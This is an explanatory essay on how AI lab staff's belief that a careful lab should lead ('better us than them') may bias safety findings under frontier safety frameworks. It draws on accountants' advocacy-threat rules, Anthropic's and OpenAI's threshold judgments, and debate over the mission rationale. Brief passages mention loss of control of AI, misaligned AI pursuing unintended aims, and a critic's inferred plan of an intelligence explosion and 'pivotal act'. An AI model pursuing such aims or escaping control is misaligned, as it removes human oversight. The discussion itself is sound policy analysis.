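# How the belief "better us than them" may bias AI labs' safety judgments

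## What is an advocacy threat, and which AI safety judgments could it affect?

In accounting ethics, an advocacy threat is the risk that an accountant will promote an organisation's position so far that they can no longer judge it objectively. This matters because investors and the public rely on auditors to check what companies report about themselves, and an auditor who has taken the company's side may check badly without meaning to. Staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have a similar task when they assess how dangerous their own employer's models are. Many of them also believe that a careful lab should stay at the frontier because less careful labs will otherwise lead. This belief, the mission rationale (or "better us than them"), gives them a cause to promote while they are judging the models.

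### What accountants mean by the term

ICAEW's *Code of Ethics 2026* (2026), which applies to chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines an advocacy threat as the threat that an accountant will promote the position of a client or an employer "to the point that the accountant's objectivity is compromised". The code is adapted from the international text that the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) issued in October 2025. The definition's inclusion of employers matters because the people who assess models inside an AI lab have no client. For accountants who serve clients, ICAEW's examples are promoting a client's shares, acting for the client in a legal dispute and lobbying for legislation on its behalf. For an accountant employed by a company, the example is having the opportunity to manipulate a prospectus (the document a company issues to raise money from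 investors) to get better financing.

ICAEW names four other threats: self-interest, self-review (having to evaluate one's own earlier work), familiarity (too much sympathy after a long or close relationship) and intimidation. People easily confuse self-interest with advocacy. Self-interest is the risk that a financial or other personal stake, such as shares in the employer or a bonus that depends on results, will sway a judgment. The two threats tend to occur together because employees with valuable shares often speak well of the company, and ICAEW accepts that one circumstance can create several threats. But either threat can exist without the other. A researcher might own no shares, have turned down a better-paid job elsewhere, and have spent three years telling friends and regulators that the world is safer with this company in front. Removing a financial interest could not fix this advocacy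 threat, because the researcher has none. A contractor who thinks the mission is marketing but collects a bonus on launch day faces a self-interest threat without an advocacy threat.

Accountants may promote their employer's legitimate goals so long as they state nothing false or misleading, and ICAEW adds that doing so "usually would not create an advocacy threat". By that standard, a safety researcher can usually defend the company on a podcast without creating an advocacy threat, provided nothing they say is false or misleading. It becomes a problem if the researcher's commitment to the company affects a judgment that other people expect to be objective. ICAEW separately warns about conscious and unconscious bias, and two of the biases it lists fit this concern well, namely confirmation bias (giving more weight to information that supports an existing belief) and groupthink.

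Auditors must be independent as well as objective, and independence has two parts. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would lead a reasonable, informed outsider to doubt the auditor's objectivity. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, gives the example of an audit firm that has agreed to help defend its client in court if the need arises. The firm's auditors might still examine the accounts with open minds, but the guide says that independence of mind "is not enough", because an impartial observer must be able to see the auditor as independent. One good reason for this rule is that the observer can't inspect the auditor's state of mind, and the auditor may not be able to inspect it very well either.

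The more a figure depends on judgment, the more an auditor's sympathies can affect it. Suppose an auditor has spent a year publicly defending a boiler manufacturer against customers who say its boilers are faulty, and now has to audit the company's accounts. The auditor's loyalties can't change the cash balance, because the bank confirms it. But the company has also set aside £20 million for customers' claims, and its lawyers think the bill could be anything from £15 million to £60 million, depending on what the courts make of evidence that the auditor has been calling weak on television. The auditor may approve the £20 million in good faith, where a colleague who had never heard of the boilers would have insisted on £40 million, and nobody could prove either of them wrong.

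### Findings and decisions at AI labs

Some of AI labs' safety judgments are more like the boiler claims than the cash balance. Labs make these judgments under safety frameworks, which are their published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. In announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first, and that California, New York and the European Union had since started to require developers to publish such documents. OpenAI (2026) has added a separate document on how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules, and keeps its voluntary framework as the foundation.

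The founding idea was a conditional promise: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, then the developer will introduce stricter safeguards. The level of ability that sets this off is a capability threshold. One of those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI has two levels, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes without precedent, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. (Some frameworks also contain competitor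 clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards because of what rivals do.)

Employees do most of this work. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They share the result with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety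 Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

These procedures involve both findings and decisions to proceed. A finding is the factual part of a risk judgment, such as whether the model has crossed a threshold or how likely serious harm is. A decision to proceed is the choice to train, use or release the model, given the finding and everything else at stake. The mission rationale is a legitimate consideration in the decision, but not in the finding. If a reckless rival is about to release something worse, that may be a good reason to release a safer model first, but it isn't evidence about whether the safer model can help someone make a pathogen.

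In August 2026 OpenAI had to make both a finding about a model's capabilities and a decision about how to respond. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then decided to extend its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools and to keep many Astra workloads on hold until they met stricter security rules. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, citing both the Astra evidence and an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Another company could have accepted the same finding and continued training.

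Anthropic builds a similar separation into its reports. For each danger, experts analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. They then assess the overall risk, and the report separately explains whether the benefits justify it. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. Under these rules, a rival's behaviour should not make a dangerous model look safe, but the same two people have the final say on both the assessment and the plans. One of them, the chief executive Dario Amodei, is also the company's most prominent advocate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that a company run as Anthropic means to be can lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. Chief executives are supposed to make such arguments, and honest promotion is normally harmless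 under the accountants' code, but Amodei also signs off the findings that could slow down the strategy he promotes.

Findings and decisions partly overlap. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. How often a safeguard fails is a factual question, but how low the remaining risk must be depends partly on values. A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group has to cover both.

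### Why findings are often close

When labs wrote their first thresholds, they expected to be able to tell when a model had crossed one, but this has proved harder than they expected. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the thresholds it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of testing models could not settle whether a model had crossed them. Its main example was biology. By then its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says that in cases like these it was cautious and applied the safeguards anyway.

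The threshold for automated AI research leaves even more to judgment. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one, and because progress compounds, this takes far more than twice the usual yearly gain. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is a factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, which a single year at double speed would have to match.

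Whether AI can replace the whole research staff has so far been much easier to judge than the doubling. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November 2026, seemed close to replacing them. To judge the doubling, assessors have to compare actual progress with the progress AI would have made without AI's help, which nobody can observe. They must also judge whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly explains a substantial part of any speed-up, and whether the trend looks likely to accelerate further. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen also counts. The company rewrote the definition in July 2026 and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

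The measurements then came out very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and, according to Zinner, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both organisations were significantly uncertain.

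In November Anthropic concluded in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the safety document concerns a single model.

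A finding like this is a close determination, meaning that competent assessors could read the evidence differently. An advocate's sympathies can therefore influence the finding, but bias is also hard to identify, because an assessor who reaches the convenient conclusion may simply have found the evidence for it stronger.

A finding can also rest on a weak argument without having been shown to be wrong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This criticism concerns Anthropic's argument and leaves open how large the risk was.

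### Where the comparison with auditors breaks down

A lab safety researcher who drafts a Risk Report is more like the accountant who prepares a company's books than the outside auditor who checks them. ICAEW requires independence of accountants who carry out audits and similar checks for the benefit of others. An accountant employed by a company must be objective, but is also responsible for furthering the employer's legitimate objectives. No professional code binds the researcher as the international code binds auditors; the main rules are the employer's own and whatever the law requires.

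Lab staff lack independence in appearance, since any outsider can see who pays them. Independence of mind is harder to judge, because an employee can have it when an outsider doesn't. Outside reviewers such as METR come closer to the auditor's role, and Anthropic requires them to have incentives to be candid, no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The last two requirements address self-interest and familiarity, but a reviewer could meet both and still think it vital that Anthropic stay ahead.

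The term "advocacy" also fits the mission rationale awkwardly. An auditor who defends a client takes a side in someone else's dispute, whereas the mission rationale is a belief about the world. It may be true, and many people could hold it without promoting it. In their case, the worry is more about confirmation bias than about advocacy in the accountants' strict sense, but the feared effect on a finding that could go either way is the same.

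A threat is a condition that may bias judgment. Accountants who identify one must evaluate how serious it is, but need to act only if it exceeds an acceptable level. When ICAEW's code uses "might" in discussing a threat, it does not imply any particular likelihood. An advocacy threat at an AI lab would therefore not show that anyone there had reached a biased finding. Showing that would require evidence about how people with such commitments judge and what the labs have concluded.

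## What is the "better us than them" argument, and who believes it?

The mission rationale is an argument with four premises. Labs seldom set it out in full, but at its strongest it goes like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not our lab takes part.
2. How safely this goes depends on who is in the lead.
3. We are more careful than whoever would probably lead in our place.
4. We can have much influence only if we stay at or near the frontier.

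Conclusion: we should stay at the frontier.

The first premise is only that one lab's withdrawal would not stop AI, so a person can accept the argument and still want governments to slow every lab down at once. The third premise compares the lab with its likely replacement, so a lab that is careless by any ordinary standard could still satisfy it if the replacement would be worse.

Because the argument rests on the difference in risk between labs, it can justify going ahead even when the danger is enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 15% if a careful one does. Anyone who accepts the premises will want the careful lab to lead, just as they would if the figures were 6% and 1%. But the careful lab's work might also speed up its competitors. If that added more than five percentage points to the risk, the lab would do better to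 stay out. The argument therefore depends on a further assumption, usually unstated, that the good a careful lab does at the frontier outweighs the harm of adding another competitor there.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the critic Nate Soares summarizes lab leaders as saying that they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. Soares calls this an excuse, but admits he has no confident answer about what is right in such circumstances. He is confident only that people who take on the job have an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances.

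### How one lab's argument became the next lab's

Sam Altman made a version of the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Altman then suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at the start-up investor Y Combinator. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would receive start-up-like pay.

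The first premise is there almost word for word, and "someone other than Google" implies the third. Musk's emails from the following year make his own objection to Google clearer. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that DeepMind, the AI company Google acquired in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.) Musk was afraid of who would end up with the power. A separate fear is that a developer will cut corners and lose control of its system, and a lab might be the better choice on one count and the worse on the other. People who say "better us than them" often don't specify which they mean.

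The fourth premise comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough without it. But OpenAI also made an unusual promise in the charter, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

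This version of the mission rationale included a condition under which OpenAI would stop competing. If the third premise turned out to be false because an equally careful project was about to get there first, OpenAI would no longer have a reason to stay ahead and would help that project instead. The weakness is that the charter names nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. People who founded a company because they distrusted the leading lab may demand a lot from a rival before helping it.

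OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so it had apparently not withdrawn the promise. But it had published a new set of principles that April, and Euronews (2026) found no mention in them of stepping aside for anyone. The new document describes OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. It also has a different "them". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman now argues that power over superintelligence will either be concentrated in a few companies or spread among the people, and OpenAI says it is working for the second. The Decoder noted that he leaves out a third possibility, a market of many competing providers. It is unclear which document OpenAI would follow if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI.

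The argument had already led seven former OpenAI employees, headed by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, to found a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. A profile by The Information, published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), reported that Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI will end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some people inside Anthropic joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname.

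OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI. Both times, the founders could say, perhaps correctly, that the leading lab should not be trusted, and another company joined the competition to build frontier AI.

Anthropic's own early statement of its reasons says surprisingly little about beating anybody. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explains that a major reason for its existence is the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It gives four grounds for this:

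- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in AI close to human level, and researchers can't do much about these problems without access to such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One of Anthropic's examples is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could provide it.

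All four grounds support the fourth premise and concern research. A lab could satisfy them by staying close behind the leader, and to some extent Anthropic did. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and released Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also acknowledged the unstated assumption, and described a balancing act. It wanted to make every effort to keep research done for safety from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it did not want to be so cautious that the most safety-conscious researchers worked only on outdated systems.

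The essay also says that if the evidence suggested nobody could make advanced AI safe, Anthropic would see its job as sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. The first premise depends partly on the forecast of very rapid progress, about which the company conceded that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

Later statements put rivals at the centre. The commenter kouteiheika, on the forum Hacker News in December 2025, quoted a passage in which Anthropic describes itself as a company that believes it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history and presses on anyway. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the passage continues, labs that focus on safety should be at the frontier and not "cede that ground" to developers who care less about it. That is close to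 the whole argument in one sentence, and it refers readers to the 2023 essay for support, although the essay had argued mostly from the needs of research. (The commenter was unimpressed, and thought the real danger was that the rich would monopolise the technology.)

The argument has also become less conditional. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive took the arrival of powerful AI as given, describing humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". He accepted that the outcome is uncertain, and dismissed the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling.

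The fourth premise also became more demanding. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply that Amodei wrote in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy of a race to the top, in which a careful lab leads its rivals to copy its safety practices. He said he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind this strategy are "hugely more effective" if the lab is at the frontier. Calvin had also objected to a blunter remark from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that one better. Still, the remark goes well beyond the 2023 essay, because a lab that only needs access to strong models for research can be in second place. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the same change from the inside, as a move from staying near the frontier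 without accelerating it to seeing faster progress as desirable.

### How many staff believe it?

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks lab employees whether they believe the mission rationale. The closest is probably *New Survey*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which asked 92 leading experts from AGI labs, academia and civil society how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Lab staff were only part of the small sample of 51 who replied. Their answers also don't show whether they believe the rationale, because someone who agrees that labs should test their models before release could think either that their own lab must lead or that it should close.

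A staff petition offers much larger numbers, but they are easy to misread. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on a count of the signatures by company:

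| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the shares are rough and may not represent ordinary staff. Even exact figures would not show who accepts the mission rationale, because someone who believes their lab must not fall behind has a strong reason to want a slowdown that binds every lab. Amodei himself signed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus among AI's builders that progress may soon have to slow but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. That consensus is compatible with the first premise. Employees who didn't sign might reject the argument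 or never have read the letter.

The remaining evidence is reporting and personal testimony, most of it about Anthropic. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's culture, including current and former employees. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), the reporters found that the beliefs people there treat as obvious include that AI that supersedes humans is inevitable, which is a strong form of the first premise, and that the United States must limit China's AI development. For some staff, then, "them" presumably means a country as well as a rival company. A former employee who left in 2026 summed up the prevailing attitude, unsympathetically, as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

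Selection probably helped make such beliefs common. Former employees told the Post that Anthropic screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office roles, and Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Even so, early employees were not unanimous. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a lunch in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office. Somebody said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A colleague replied that some of them were there because the technology was really cool, and there was an awkward pause before the conversation moved on. Vendrov wrote this down years later and gives only the gist, but the anecdote suggests that a company's official reason for existing may not be why its employees work there.

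In a harsher essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), the former employee argues that a company of thousands can only coordinate around a very short message, and that Anthropic's is "we are the good guys". Vendrov thinks people there will generally support whatever increases the company's power, as long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys, or at least no worse than Altman. If that is right, many employees hold the third premise more as part of how they see themselves than as a conclusion they have reached. But Vendrov's experience of the company dates from around 2023, and Vendrov admits to imagining the essay's scene of the founders making up their minds in a tent at a desert festival.

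Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 people, and the belief may well have become less common there. Nolan's sources say the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports, less strongly than its headline, that Amodei worries new hires are not there for the mission. Employees who came for the money would bring more of a self-interest threat and less of an advocacy threat. But the average employee affects the company's safety findings much less than the small group who draft and approve the Risk Reports. Nobody has surveyed that group either, though Amodei, one of the two final signatories, has stated the belief in public many times.

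The most careful statement of the argument from someone about to join a lab is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because frontier companies can do some valuable things that others can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the strongest models, and Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He judged that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race. When he pictured the AI industry without Anthropic, he wrote, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case". He added that the comparison might mislead, partly because it also requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

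Yet Carlsmith thinks the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future is in the double digits, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He therefore relies on something like the first premise while hoping that governments will make it false. He also rejects the conclusion as a permanent rule. He says a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on its doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

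Carlsmith's post also gives a reason not to assume that people who work at a lab believe the argument. He writes that he might work at a company that did more harm than good if his own work there did good, and that he knows people doing this at labs he thinks are much worse than Anthropic. A safety researcher's presence at a lab is therefore weak evidence that the researcher wants the lab to win. Carlsmith expected working at Anthropic to influence his opinions, since people absorb the views around them, and was glad he had published his main views on AI before he arrived. Few new employees have probably thought about the argument this hard, so his post is better evidence of how much of it a thoughtful person can accept than of what his colleagues believe.

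Other Anthropic researchers have been just as blunt about the danger without saying whether the company should lead. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, added that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. Both still worked there, which fits the mission rationale but also Carlsmith's more modest reason for taking a job. They were responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team, had left shortly before, partly over doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Coxon and Zarkesh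 show that some insiders come to reject the argument, but people who resign over a belief are far more likely to write about it than people who quietly stop holding it and stay.

At OpenAI the public statements are fewer and less direct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This rejects an unconditional race, but he could still think that OpenAI should keep up until everyone agrees to slow down. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to that report, rank-and-file staff at both companies had begun to suspect that their leaders were too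 intent on winning the race to care whether internal models were safe. Some researchers wanted to halt all new training. Others were sure that people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became, a belief that would justify continuing without the mission rationale.

There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind. Its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, signed the July letter, as Fortune (2026) reported, and so did nearly 200 others at Google. Their signatures show that they want governments to be able to slow AI down, but not whether they think Google should be ahead in the meantime.

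## Is the argument sound?

The mission rationale is a respectable argument, but whether it holds for a particular lab depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The first premise, that AI is coming anyway, is fairly safe to assume if one lab stops, but much less safe if all of them do. The premise that a lab is more careful than its competitors may well be true of some labs, though it can't be true of every lab that believes it. The argument depends mostly on an unstated assumption that a careful competitor does more good than harm, and the evidence for and against that is poor.

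### "It is coming anyway"

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, in an essay against utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences). In his example, George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

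If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and objected even more to the idea that it was obviously right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and not in the same way for what someone else does after we refuse. If George must give up his deepest convictions whenever someone worse would otherwise do the work, then other people's plans determine how he lives.

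A lab can reply that George's principles won't help the people his replacement's weapons kill. That reply is strong when human survival is at stake. But George has a better case for taking the job than the labs have for building frontier AI. His laboratory has one vacancy, so by filling it he keeps the zealot out, and he can then do good just by working slowly. Anthropic's founders didn't keep anyone out when they left OpenAI. OpenAI carried on, and the world had one more frontier lab. A lab also can't work slowly if it means to stay at the frontier.

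Events in early 2026 came closer to the original story. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026). So somebody else did take the job, although OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Anthropic could have foreseen that a rival might step in but refused anyway, so it evidently doesn't think that "someone else will do it" justifies everything.

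The premise also leaves open when AI will arrive. Even if powerful AI is certain to come, a lab can bring the date forward, and the lost time may matter. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, yet Google treated language models as an emergency only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's choices seem to have brought powerful AI a good deal closer, even if it was coming anyway.

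Even if each frontier lab is right that the others would carry on without it, that doesn't mean AI would arrive on schedule if they all stopped. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a related complaint about the AI companies to Axios: "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

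The labs' best answer is that no lab controls its many rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes presumably never had the computing power to compete, but some rivals do catch up. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Anthropic said in October 2026 that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic had first had such models in February. On that evidence, one lab stopping would delay a given ability by months.

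Even this example is complicated by the possibility that Anthropic may have helped its rival catch up. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up Chinese developers through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that happened with GLM-5.3, some of the rival's speed came from Claude, and the example is weaker evidence that "they would have got there anyway" without Anthropic's progress.

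### Does it matter who leads?

Amodei says the way developers build AI matters enormously, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

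The argument is hard to dispute, but how much the leader's identity matters depends on how hard powerful AI is to control. If it is easy, almost any competent lab will manage. If it is far beyond what any current lab can do, the careful lab will fail too. A careful leader matters most when the difficulty falls between these extremes. Mowshowitz says much the same about Anthropic. In his view, the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within the range of its methods. If they go well beyond that range, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

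Leadership could matter even if control were easy. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) concedes that the company's strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is negligible. Presumably this is because an obedient superintelligence would do whatever its owner wanted, so it would matter a great deal who owned it.

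A harder problem for the premise is that labs other than the leader can also cause a disaster. The paper on the triple risk mentions the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious actor to determine the outcome when each of several can take a dangerous step alone. Suppose a careful lab builds a very powerful model in February and handles it perfectly. A careless rival that reaches the same level in October can still cause the disaster the careful lab avoided. Being ahead helps only if the leader uses the time well, such as by finding safety methods the rival will adopt or persuading governments to act. The second premise therefore depends on the fourth.

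### Can every lab be the careful one?

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. If two labs each believe they are more careful than the other, at least one is wrong. So a lab's staff believing that their lab is more careful is only weak evidence for an outsider who knows nothing else about it.

The objection is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the premise compares a lab with its likely replacement, not with every competitor. Two labs that disagree about which of them is better could both be right that they are safer than a third. They could also be worried about different dangers, one about loss of control and the other about abuse of power.

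The premise should be defended with evidence, and there is some. CA23 calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" but its models "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, which roughly means that they misbehave less often in the ordinary ways today's models do. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own opinion because it comes from a critic. But it concerns present models, and the premise is about who would better handle much stronger ones.

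The gap between labs may also be narrowing. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic's competitors came to share many of its concerns about AI. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026, the kind of step Anthropic's founders doubted it would take. This is good for the world, but it weakens the argument, because a lab that justifies its place in the race by its rivals' faults loses some of that justification each time they improve. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic therefore has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, which could also affect how staff judge their own models.

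### Does influence require being at the frontier?

Anthropic's early case for working with frontier models mostly allowed for staying slightly behind, and organisations with no models, such as METR, also influence the labs. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that the race to the top "only works" if the company practising it is at the frontier. Amodei actually wrote that it is much more effective there, which is easier to defend but is a weaker argument for staying at the frontier. It implies that a lab that fell behind would lose some of its influence rather than all of it, so the lab can ask whether the extra safety from slowing down would be worth that loss.

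CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Its main objection is to a more ambitious plan, which Anthropic has not announced but which CA23 infers from the company's behaviour to be its real strategy. Under this plan, Anthropic would race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on safety research. After that it would complete an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to end the danger from AI.

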